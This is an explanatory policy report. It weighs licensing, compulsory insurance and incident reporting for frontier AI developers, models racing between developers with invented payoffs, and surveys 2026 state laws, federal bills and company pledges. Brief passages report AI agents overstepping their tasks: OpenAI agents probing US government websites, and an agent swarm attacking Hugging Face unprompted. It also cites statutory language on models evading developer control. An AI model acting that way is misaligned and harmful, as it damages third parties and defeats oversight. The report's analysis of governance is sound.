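# Licensing, mandatory insurance and incident reporting for frontier AI, and whether insurance prices the risk or only spreads it

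## The three tools and the harm they are meant to prevent

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day, and a frontier developer is a company that trains them. Legislators and scholars have proposed three tools to make these companies take more care. A licensing requirement bars a company from developing, using or releasing a covered model without official permission. An insurance requirement obliges the company to carry insurance that pays the people its models harm. A reporting duty obliges it to tell a public authority when something has gone wrong. All three respond to the complaint that a developer decides how much to spend on safety but will not bear most of the loss if it spends too little.

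The three tools are meant to prevent catastrophic harm. California's frontier AI statute, SB 53 (reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. Some recent disasters have cost far more than $1 billion. *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) puts the cost of the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack at roughly $10 billion worldwide and the cost of the coronavirus pandemic to the United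 States at about $16 trillion.

### Why a developer may spend too little on safety

Economists call a cost that falls on outsiders an externality. Suppose (the figures are invented) that a containment measure costs $30 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of a $1 billion accident from 5 per cent to 1 per cent. It prevents $40 million of expected loss a year, so it is worth buying. But if the developer would bear only a quarter of the accident's cost, in repairs and lost customers, and outsiders would bear the rest, the measure saves the developer only $10 million. A company that counts only its own money will decline it. Internalising the cost means making the developer answerable for the whole $1 billion, so that buying the measure saves it money. The aim is to prevent accidents only where prevention costs less than the expected loss, so the developer would still decline, and by this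 reasoning should decline, a measure that cost $60 million and prevented the same $40 million.

Markets sometimes give companies enough reason to prevent harm without regulation. In *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, the legal scholar Weil (2026) gives the example of Underwriters Laboratories, a private body that certifies electrical goods. Manufacturers pay for its tests, but the tests stay rigorous because the people who buy a toaster are usually the people it might burn. Much of the danger from frontier AI falls on people other than the customer. An AI agent that breaks into another company's network may not harm its own developer or user, so customer demand gives only a weak reason to prevent the break-in. Contracts do not help much either. The Institute for Law & AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025) would let developers, users and intermediaries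 largely decide by contract how to divide liability among themselves, but it makes an exception for harm to third parties, who have no contract through which to bargain.

The ordinary legal remedy is third-party liability, which requires a company to compensate people it harms who have no contract with it. Under negligence, the victim must show that the company was careless. Strict liability removes that requirement, and the Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) proposes it for frontier developers. Either rule makes a company bear the cost of harm only up to the amount it can pay. A company that cannot pay the full damages a court could award is judgment-proof, and damages beyond what it can pay do not deter it.

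If an accident has probability *p* and causes a loss *L*, and the company has assets *A*, the expected loss to the world is *p* × *L*, while the expected cost to the company is *p* times the smaller of *L* and *A*. Suppose the loss is $100 billion and the company can pay $10 billion. Cutting the probability by one percentage point is worth $1 billion to everyone together and $100 million to the company. Cutting the loss from $100 billion to $50 billion is worth nothing to the company, which goes bankrupt either way. The company therefore has some incentive to make accidents less likely, though much less than the danger warrants, and none to reduce a loss that would still exceed its assets. In a short essay on nuclear liability, the Substack writer aashishreddy claims that once exposure exceeds solvency, no further safety spending reduces the firm's expected cost, but this is true only of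 measures that reduce the size of the loss without bringing it below the firm's assets.

Bankruptcy is only one of the reasons Trout gives for underinvestment. He also cites the race for a market in which the winner takes most of the value, safety research that benefits competitors, companies' temptation to free-ride on the industry's reputation, and young companies' tendency to neglect rare disasters. Trout works for a start-up that sells AI insurance services, so he may have a commercial interest in the remedies he proposes, but his explanation of underinvestment does not depend on insurance being the solution.

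### What each tool does

Under licensing, an authority examines the company or the model before harm occurs, and may refuse permission, attach conditions to it or later withdraw it. Because the authority can stop a dangerous activity outright, licensing can work even when victims cannot sue or the developer cannot afford to pay them, which are the cases where liability is weakest. But officials must judge safety in advance, usually knowing less about the system than the people who built it. OpenAI openly advocated licensing in 2023, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank.

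After an event has happened, a reporting duty requires the developer to describe it to an authority by a deadline. In California, the deadline is 15 days for a critical safety incident and 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The authority can then investigate, pass on a warning, or keep count. Reporting does not compensate anyone or halt a model, so its effect on how careful developers are is mostly indirect. However, it supplies data the other tools need. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, recall that early cyber policies covered little besides breaches of personal data, because state laws required companies to report those breaches and insurers therefore had some figures on them.

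Insurance puts an insurer's capital behind the developer's liability, so that victims can collect compensation, and it charges the developer for the risk before any harm occurs. If the law makes cover compulsory, a developer that cannot get it is also barred from operating. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* gives the example of oil tankers: nearly all major oil ports require a ship to have liability cover before it docks, and tankers carrying Iranian oil stopped taking on new cargoes when they could not get it. In that respect, compulsory insurance is rather like a licence granted by private companies. Weil welcomes this result where a developer cannot afford the premium that its own practices call for. It is harder to welcome if insurers refuse everyone, careful or not, because they fear correlated losses (losses that strike many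 policyholders at once from a single cause), since the requirement would then amount to a ban that no legislature had voted for.

### One insurance contract, from premium to claim

Suppose a frontier developer buys a one-year liability policy, again with invented figures. During underwriting, the insurer examines the developer's models, security and customers to decide whether to cover the company, on what conditions and at what price. It charges a premium of $3 million, which it keeps whether or not a loss occurs. The policy has a deductible of $5 million, the part of a loss the developer pays itself, and a policy limit of $100 million, the most the insurer will pay above the deductible. An exclusion removes cover for losses caused by chemical or biological weapons.

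In June an agent running on the developer's model breaks into a hospital's network, and the hospital wins $65 million in court. The developer makes a claim, and it pays the first $5 million and the insurer pays the other $60 million. If the court had awarded $400 million, the insurer would have paid $100 million and the developer would have owed the first $5 million and the remaining $295 million. The hospital would have lost whatever the developer couldn't pay. If someone had used the model to make a biological weapon, the exclusion would have applied and the insurer would have paid nothing. Insurers can also refuse a claim when the policyholder has broken the terms of the contract, which Trout notes can include acting recklessly.

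If the insurer puts the chance of that $65 million award at 4 per cent a year and, for simplicity, ignores every other claim, its expected payout is 4 per cent of $60 million, or $2.4 million. The rest of the $3 million premium goes towards its expenses and the capital it must hold in reserve. The calculation leaves out excluded losses and losses above the limit, which is why Weil, who favours compulsory cover, concedes that extreme and very improbable catastrophes are unlikely to affect the premium. If the developer improves its containment and the chance falls to 2 per cent, the expected payout halves, but the premium falls only if the insurer can see the improvement and chooses to reward it.

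### Pricing a risk and spreading it

Every insurance policy spreads risk to some degree, but it may or may not price risk as well. Suppose a car insurer covers a thousand drivers. Nine hundred are careful and cause an average of $500 of damage each per year, while a hundred are reckless and cause an average of $5,500 each. The total is $1 million, so the insurer can pay all the victims by charging every driver $1,000, leaving aside its own expenses. This spreads the risk without pricing it. The careful drivers each pay $500 too much, the reckless drivers each pay $4,500 too little, and a reckless driver who reforms saves nothing. A rival insurer uses crash records, or a device that logs speed and braking, to charge careful drivers $500 and reckless drivers $5,500. This is risk pricing, because the premium falls when a driver's own conduct makes a loss less likely or smaller. The rival also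 spreads risk, since a careful driver who has one terrible crash does not pay for it alone.

The same drivers illustrate the two other terms. Moral hazard is the tendency to take less care once someone else will pay, as when a driver with full cover follows the car in front too closely. Deductibles exist largely to limit moral hazard, which a flat premium does nothing to reduce. A driver with $3,000 in savings who causes a $300,000 injury is judgment-proof because he can't pay most of the damages, so the threat of a lawsuit beyond the first $3,000 does little to deter him. Weil observes that nearly every US state requires car owners to carry liability cover, which gives the victim someone to collect from. Moral hazard is less of a worry with such a driver than it first appears, because he had little financial reason to be careful before he was insured. Trout argues along these lines that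 insurance tends to reduce harm where the policyholder's incentives were already poor.

Premiums can vary widely between customers without reflecting how carefully each one behaves. Schwarcz and Wolff report that cyber insurers, unable to measure how well a company protects itself, mostly set premiums by its revenue or industry, so a company that invests in better safeguards often pays no less. Trout answers that even crude premiums rise with the scale of activity and therefore discourage excessive activity. Both observations seem right, but Trout's is about how much a company does, while Schwarcz and Wolff's is about how safely it does it. A per-mile charge encourages a motorist to drive less, but not more carefully. A premium tied to an AI developer's revenue would likewise make growth more expensive without increasing the return on better containment.

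### Who counts as a frontier developer

California's statute (SB 53), the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* share two thresholds. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations (a one followed by 26 zeros), including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and a frontier developer is anyone who trains such a model or begins to train it. A large frontier developer also had, together with its affiliates, gross revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. In California, every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents, but only large ones must publish a safety framework describing how they manage catastrophic risk. SB 53's sponsors raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to meet opponents'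 concerns, according to an analysis by a committee of the California State Assembly.

Training compute serves as a proxy for danger because a company can know it in advance, but thresholds based on it may cover few models. Using estimates by the research group Epoch AI, CSIS counted three models above 10^26 operations as of May 2026, from xAI and OpenAI, and about fifteen more between 10^25 and 10^26, where the European Union's AI Act already imposes its heaviest duties on model developers. Three is probably a minimum, since the count relies on outsiders' estimates and the state definitions also include companies that have only started a training run. Federal bills do not all use the same threshold. The AI Kill Switch Act, as described in Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), would cover systems that cost over $100 million in computing to train and that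 earned their operator at least $500 million in the prior year. That wording might well exclude a newly released system because it has no earnings yet.

### Where the tools stood in December 2026

Of the three tools, only reporting had become binding law for frontier developers in the United States by late November 2026. According to the lawyer Tam, who surveyed the field at that time, California's act took effect in January 2026, New York's takes effect in January 2027, and the federal proposals had not yet passed. Illinois's act also takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, a note by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

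New York has a registration requirement that resembles a licence. From January 2027, no large frontier developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement identifies the company, its owners and its contacts, and filing it involves no official judgment that the model is safe.

As of December 2026, no jurisdiction was known to require insurance against catastrophic AI harm. The evidence for this is fairly good in the United States. Weil, writing on 29 July 2026, presents compulsory cover as something Congress could add to a pending bill, and Tam's later survey mentions safety frameworks, incident reports, audits and whistleblower channels but no duty to insure. The evidence is weaker for other countries, where no such law has been found but one may exist.

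| Tool | Enacted | Proposed | Practised informally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence | No safety licence found; New York registration from January 2027 | Federal bills for pre-release evaluation and shutdown powers | Five developers have agreements for federal testing before release (CSIS) |
| Insurance | No requirement found | Compulsory liability cover (Weil) | Some developers buy limited cover; some large technology companies insure themselves through subsidiaries (Trout) |
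| Reporting | California, in force since January 2026; New York and Illinois from January 2027 | Federal reporting duties in several bills | Some public disclosure by companies, such as OpenAI's of the Hugging Face breach in July 2026 (Broadband Breakfast) |

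## Finding out why developers cut safety: competition or lack of trust

A developer that bears only part of the cost of an accident has reason to underspend on safety even if it has no rivals. Rivals could make this worse in two ways. In a coordination failure, each developer would be careful if it were sure the others would be, but it rushes because it isn't sure. Under competitive pressure, each developer gains by rushing whatever the others do. Inspectors and incident reports might be enough to end a coordination failure, but they would not end competitive pressure, which persists even when every developer knows what the others are doing.

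One objection to plans that rely on openness and voluntary promises is that competitive pressure causes unsafe racing, so reassuring developers about one another will not slow them. No single writer seems to make exactly this objection. Karpf (2026) comes close in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, since he blames a race for market share and investors' money and doubts that the industry should police itself. Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, calls the race a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both would prefer that neither did. But he also says that firms cut corners because they cannot trust competitors not to exploit their caution. These two claims are hard to reconcile, because in a prisoner's dilemma a firm that trusted its competitors would still gain by cutting corners.

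### Two games with invented payoffs

Suppose two developers each decide whether to go carefully or fast, without seeing the other's choice. The payoffs are invented and stand for long-run profit. If both are careful, each gets 50. If both go fast, each gets 40, because they lose money to accidents and repairs. A careful developer with a fast rival gets 20. Two versions of this game differ only in the payoff for going fast against a careful rival. In the pressure game it is 70, because the fast developer takes most of the market. In the coordination game it is 45, because the fast developer also bears all the blame when something goes wrong.

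| Developer's own choice | Payoff if the rival is careful | Payoff if the rival is fast |
|---|---|---|
| Careful (either game) | 50 | 20 |
| Fast, pressure game | 70 | 40 |
| Fast, coordination game | 45 | 40 |

In the pressure game, a developer gains 20 by going fast, whether its rival is careful (70 rather than 50) or fast (40 rather than 20). Both developers therefore go fast and get 40, though each would get 50 if both were careful. If an inspector proves to each that the other is careful, each speeds up because it could then get 70.

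In the coordination game the same inspector solves the problem, since a developer whose rival is careful gets 50 from care and 45 from speed. Without the inspector, the outcome depends on how likely each developer thinks its rival is to be careful. If it puts that probability at *p*, care is worth 20 + 30*p* on average and speed is worth 40 + 5*p*, so care is better only when *p* is above 0.8. A developer with three independent rivals, any one of which could spoil the result, would need to be about 93 per cent sure that each will be careful. Companies that would all prefer to be careful can therefore end up racing because of fairly modest doubts about each other.

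Now suppose the law charges developers for going fast. In the pressure game, any charge above 20 makes care the better choice. A charge of 15 is too small, so both developers still race and end up poorer. A charge of 25 cuts the fast payoffs from 70 and 40 to 45 and 15, below the 50 and 20 that care brings. Both developers then go carefully, so neither pays the charge and each ends up with 50 instead of 40. A developer may therefore sincerely want the law to charge for speed even though it would not slow down alone. In the coordination game, even a charge of 10 lowers the confidence a developer needs in its rival from 80 per cent to 40. But the charge must fall on speed, since a flat insurance premium would leave the advantage of going fast in the pressure game at 20.

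### Whether a large enough danger restrains the race

Some people expect the scale of the possible catastrophe to restrain developers even without a charge for the risk. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay by a philosophy teacher, makes this argument precise. Let *W* be the value of winning the race with a system the winner controls, *D* the loss if the winner loses control, and *q* the probability of losing control. If nobody builds, everyone gets zero. A developer that builds alone can expect (1 − *q*)*W* − *qD*, which is positive only when *q* is below *W*/(*W* + *D*). The race is a prisoner's dilemma below that threshold and a stag hunt, a type of coordination game, above it. If the catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10 per cent, and the essay notes that Musk and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, have both given probabilities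 of at least 10 per cent. However, the ratio depends on personal values. A commenter on the essay observes that someone who expects superintelligence to save them from ageing may value winning very highly, which raises the threshold.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion. In its model, the catastrophe enters every player's payoff identically, so it cancels out when a player compares waiting with deploying. Players therefore race no matter how large the catastrophe would be.

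The disagreement is about whether one developer's restraint prevents anything. Subtracting an expected loss of 30 from every payoff in the pressure game changes no developer's choice. If the loss applies only when at least one developer goes fast, the payoff for going fast alone drops from 70 to 40, below the 50 each developer gets when both are careful. Going fast is still the better response to a fast rival, with a payoff of 10 rather than −10, so the pressure game has become a coordination game. This is a reasonable picture of two developers. When there are many, and some will go ahead regardless, one developer's restraint prevents little, so the expected loss cancels out of its decision as in the first case.

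Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, show how the same industry could move between these cases. In their model, two firms continuously choose how fast to advance, while safety research advances at a fixed rate, slower than the firms' top speed. Once the leading firm's capabilities outrun safety, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. When the risk is low, racing is the only equilibrium, that is, the only pattern of behavior neither firm would gain by abandoning alone. At intermediate levels, pacing is also an equilibrium. When the risk is high, pacing is the only equilibrium, and a leader stops at some distance ahead of safety until safety or its rival catches up. The firms in the model count only their own lost profits, and Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also counted losses to society. Liability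 might therefore allow reassurance to stop a race that it otherwise could not.

### Racing models and the number of rivals

Economists have several formal models of developers trading safety for speed. Fudenberg and Koh describe an early one, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), as a model in which the incentive to finish first leads developers to sacrifice safety in a once-and-for-all decision.

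*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, June 2026) presents a newer model. It assumes that being first to artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental tasks) is enormously valuable, and that building it carelessly could be catastrophic. Each firm divides its resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which reduces the danger but slows the firm down. As more firms enter, each puts a larger share into speed, so the race becomes faster and more dangerous.

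Once the market passes a critical size, firms in this model keep racing even though reaching the goal has negative expected value for them. Dziuda explains in a Harris School of Public Policy article (2026) that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well take part and hope to win. The critical size also matters for policy, because giving each firm more resources always brings the goal nearer but can lower the danger in a market with few firms and raise it in a crowded one. The model gives some support to voluntary restraint, since a firm that convincingly commits to going slowly should lead its rivals to slow down too.

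Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, is less hopeful about one company acting alone, because in his model rivals only partly match its slowdown. In his example, three competing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A common rule that served the labs' joint interest would lengthen this to 69 months and cut the probability of catastrophe from 75 per cent to about 4 per cent. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75 per cent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and presents them as illustrations.

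Gan separates two causes of the race, the contest for the prize and each lab's habit of counting only its own share of the danger it adds. Removing the contest first closes more than 90 per cent of the gap in catastrophe probability between racing and the common rule. Averaged over both orders of removal, the contest accounts for 65 per cent. When he starts from a lower danger of 25 per cent, the two figures are 69 and 44 per cent. These figures imply that making each lab count the whole danger first, with the contest still running, would close roughly 60 per cent of the gap in the first case and 81 per cent in the second. So even in a model that stresses competition, a charge equal to the full danger would close most of the gap. The contest's share also needs some caution, because Gan sets the contest's strength at whatever level makes the labs devote half their computing power to research.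 Anything else that makes real companies race, such as overconfidence, would therefore appear in his results as competition for the prize.

### What developers did in 2026

In both payoff games a developer would rather have everyone careful (50) than everyone fast (40), so a public call for common rules fits either diagnosis. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives, signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, from the Office of Rep. George Whitesides, describes the statement as asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace automated AI development deliberately. The signatories may have wanted assurance about their rivals, or a rule to restrain everyone including themselves. A developer's behavior when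 it believes its rivals are being careful would be better evidence. In a coordination failure it would be careful too, whereas under competitive pressure it would go fast to gain an advantage.

The conditions that companies attach to their promises are a little more informative. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A company that merely mistrusted its rivals would make its pause depend on whether they were careful. Anthropic made its pause depend on its lead, which looks more like a response to competitive pressure. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026) reports that OpenAI's 2025 safety framework lets the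 company relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without them. That fits both explanations, because under either one a company's best response to a fast rival is to move fast too.

Neither game predicts that a developer will slow down alone while others go fast, but OpenAI did so more than once. It paused training of its most capable model, GPT-6 Astra, for just over two weeks before a limited release, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*. In September it paused training of its latest models after its agents had probed US government websites, as the Associated Press (2026) reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...*. One explanation is that dangerous behaviour by a company's own models raises the private cost of going fast, because the company must worry about its customers,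 courts and regulators. If so, developers do respond to a charge when they expect to pay one. But according to 80,000 Hours, OpenAI released Astra even though outside testers had told the company they could not tell whether it was safe.

Delay is expensive partly because it uses up some of the time developers have to recover their costs. The policy writer Dean Ball, quoted by Willison (2026), argues that they recoup much of the cost of training a frontier model in the few months after release, before competitors catch up and margins shrink.

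ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, implied in September that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, and pointed to Meta's own delay of a model. He may think that companies can be careful without slowing together. If instead he prefers a race to a joint slowdown, Meta is in a third kind of game, known as deadlock, and reassurance would not change its choice. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk endorsed a slowdown but added that research itself was unlikely to slow, though companies could hold back new capabilities from the public. His earlier reason for joining the race, which Friedman quotes, was that "it's happening whether I do it or not", which is close to Dziuda's explanation of why firms race at a loss.

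### Amodei's two essays

Musk was endorsing a proposal that Amodei made in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). Amodei argued for slowing down because AI was increasingly helping to build its successors, and because in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a target nobody had assigned them. He proposed that companies give independent evaluators the same access as employees, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and that governments seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to admitting evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same. Amodei called the evaluators the key to making promises about pace verifiable, and verifiable promises are the natural remedy for a coordination failure. But he also blamed commercial incentives for a race to the bottom, and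 he wanted governments to require other companies to admit evaluators.

The essay of 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), relies more on compulsion. It outlines a law for frontier developers that, according to Common Dreams (2026), would require risk assessments before training or internal use, independent testing backed by a government power to block unsafe models, embedded evaluators, and safety thresholds that a company must meet before advancing further. Companies would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop a more advanced one. Amodei would keep ordinary liability as well, according to a passage quoted in Zvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI agreed with many of the proposals but doubted that Anthropic would support them in practice, because its lobbyists had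 promoted only a draft bill that would limit the government's power to block models.

Anthropic also acted without waiting for a law. It moved the start of pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and said it would wait longer if its safety work was not ready. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the company also paused general release of new frontier models and adopted a 14-day version of the proposed wait. Amodei said no safety incident prompted the delay. If so, Anthropic's delay is harder to explain as a reaction to trouble than OpenAI's pauses are.

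Amodei calls his own explanation a race to the top. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then take more interest in the practice. In the payoff games this amounts to a bonus for care, and a bonus above 20 would work as well as a charge above 20 on speed. Amodei concedes that the commercial race to the bottom is "very real". Zvi objects that a company leading others towards better safety practices this way also leads them towards more powerful systems.

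It is hard to know how much Anthropic lost by the delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* notes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or can check the new one. The company had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in the prospectus for its share offering, where it warned that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors. Tech Trenches treats that as fair evidence that something was delayed, since false statements in a prospectus carry legal risk. Anthropic kept releasing products, and its shares rose on the day of the essay, though index funds had to buy them that day for unrelated reasons. If Anthropic lost little by the delay, it shows little about how the company would behave when taking care meant losing much more.

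Google's conduct would be a useful test, because Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, had endorsed Amodei's first essay. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a repost and not a strong source, says that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, while Anthropic was holding back. Competitive pressure would lead a company to take advantage of a careful rival, but Google may have planned those releases long before it could have known of Anthropic's delay. Overall, the year's record favours competitive pressure as the explanation, mainly because of Anthropic's condition about its lead and how much there was to lose by delaying, but the evidence is thin and companies may differ.

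### Matching each tool to a diagnosis

Reporting duties and embedded evaluators assure developers about what their rivals are doing, so they help when developers cut safety because they don't trust each other. Fudenberg and Koh find that pacing is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities for a while, since a firm that speeds up can build a larger lead before its rival responds. Evaluators inside a company could shorten that delay. Incident reports would help less, because they arrive only after something has gone wrong, and a reckless developer may not have had an incident yet. If developers cut safety because of competition, neither measure gives them a reason to slow down unless the disclosures lead to a penalty.

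Licensing can address both competition and lack of trust, because it can prevent developers from going fast and assure each one that its competitors need the same permission. To do this, the licence conditions have to limit speed. In Gan's model, forcing every lab to raise safety research from 5 to 25 per cent of its computing power lowers the probability of catastrophe only from 75 to about 54 per cent, because the labs remain free to race. He also criticises the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that six companies signed in September 2026, for providing for safety audits without limiting pace. Amodei's waiting period would set a limit, but Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI told TechCrunch that the waits were too short to stop progress from accelerating dramatically.

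Liability and compulsory insurance act as the charge. To change conduct in the pressure game, they must make going fast cost at least 20 more than going carefully, and a premium may fall short of that because it leaves out losses above the policy limit. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) suggests another approach, closer to licensing, in which insurers require minimum safety measures as a condition of cover. It argues that insurers can hold to those minimums because, unlike the competing firms, they do not have to choose between safety research and other research.

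Friedman proposes making the other frontier developers pay the damages that a bankrupt one cannot, which would give them a reason to watch each other. Riskier firms would contribute more, but the measures of risk he suggests (computing power, number of parameters and revenue) track a firm's size more than its care. The scheme's effect on development speed would therefore depend mostly on the safety agreements that companies made to protect themselves.

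A legislator who cannot tell which diagnosis is right has some reason to prefer a licence or a large charge, since either would work in both games. But if the problem turns out to be only a coordination failure, evaluators might have achieved the same result with much less interference.

### Rivals outside the jurisdiction

A rival that the law cannot reach weakens assurance. A US developer may be certain that every US competitor is careful and still expect a Chinese company to go fast, in which case care yields 20 and speed yields 40. A charge of 25 on speed would still keep the US developer careful, because speed would then yield only 15. But the foreign company pays no charge, goes fast and gets 70. A domestic licence would also fail to reach that company. If the charge or licence also covers the sale or use of a model within the country, as New York's registration rule covers deployment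 in the state, a foreign developer that wants those customers must comply. It would not restrain a developer that sells elsewhere and whose models can do harm across borders.

How much a slowdown would concede to China depends on the size of the US lead. TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development* reports Amodei's view that democracies need to keep their lead as large as possible to have room to slow down. According to Freedom Bunker, he puts the US lead over Chinese models at rarely more than six to 12 months. A single 90-day wait is a quarter to a half of that. The wait would recur with each major advance, though it would delay only the model's use in building its successor, not its sale. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that safety rules have too small an effect to matter beside the large US advantage in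 chips. That may hold for testing and paperwork, but it is less clear for a rule meant to slow development. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, go further and deny that the contest with China is a race, or that it is worth running.

Neither government has accepted these replies. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected the slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and that China's *Global Times* called Amodei's September proposal an attempt to preserve American dominance. If both governments took loss of control seriously enough, the argument of *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* would also apply between countries, and the hard part would be verification. The White House has taken steps towards an incident-reporting hotline with China, which Amodei welcomed in his second essay. The two countries could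 use a hotline to tell each other about accidents, but not to check how carefully the other is training its next model.

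## Designing a licence for frontier AI

A law can give the government one of two powers to stop a dangerous model. The first is prior approval, which bars a developer from releasing a covered model until an official agrees, so the developer has to show that the model is safe enough. The second is a power to halt. The developer may go ahead until an official objects, and the government has to show that the model is dangerous. Only prior approval is a licence in the strict sense, but several of the proposals circulating in Congress in December 2026 rely on a power to halt, and some combine the two.

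Prior approval delays safe models as well as dangerous ones. Suppose, again with invented figures, that developers release ten models a year, that approval takes 60 days, and that each day of delay costs society $5 million in lost use. Approval then costs $3 billion a year. If one of the ten models is dangerous and would do $10 billion of harm on average, approval is worth its cost only if it catches that model at least 30 percentage points more often than a power to halt it would. Cutting the wait to 20 days lowers that threshold to 10 points. The case for approval therefore depends on how fast the regulator works and how much warning it gets after a dangerous model is released. The case is strongest for models whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) anyone can download, because an order to the developer cannot recall the copies.

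### The proposals in Congress

In September 2023 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal published a framework under which an independent body would have licensed companies developing sophisticated general-purpose models. It never became law. In 2025 they tried again with a bill. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that it would have required developers of the most powerful models to submit them to the Energy Department for testing before putting them on the market. By then, according to CSIS, the federal government was worried that regulation would discourage AI development and was opposing states' attempts to regulate it. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, says the mood in Washington changed in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented cyber capabilities.

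*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before release. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft by Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would place government evaluators inside the companies. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the third, the FRONTIER Act, in July, and Trahan has since revised it without Obernolte's formal support. The revision adds disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build their successors, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Two other proposals are not yet bills: a draft that Anthropic has shown to lawmakers, and a framework by Representative Pramila Jayapal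 that would make AI companies obtain a federal charter.

| Proposal | What officials could stop | Who would decide | Ground for stopping it |
|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Release | A regulator in the Commerce Department | The model lacks approval |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Release, after government tests that start before internal use; also emergency halts | Commerce Secretary | The model seems unacceptably dangerous |
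| FRONTIER Act (July text) | Development, internal use or release, by emergency order | Commerce Secretary | Imminent catastrophic risk |
| Anthropic's draft | Release or use | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured |
| Jayapal's charter | The company's right to operate; release of high-risk systems | Congress or a new charter authority | No charter, or a high-risk system without federal approval |

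Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027. But the law firm Crowell & Moring warns in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) that the scope and timing of any law are uncertain because the president is a Republican.

### Company, training run, internal use or release

Licensing the company lets the government regulate how it is run. Under Jayapal's framework, described in *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026), executives would certify safety and compliance every quarter under penalty of perjury, and an independent chief safety officer would report to the board. Congress would approve charters for companies worth $1 billion or more. But charters would come up for renewal only every ten years, and withdrawing one would be so drastic that officials might hesitate to do it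 over a single model. Jayapal therefore adds federal approval of high-risk systems before release. Congress would also be slow to approve charters, given that it had yet to pass a federal AI law by October 2026.

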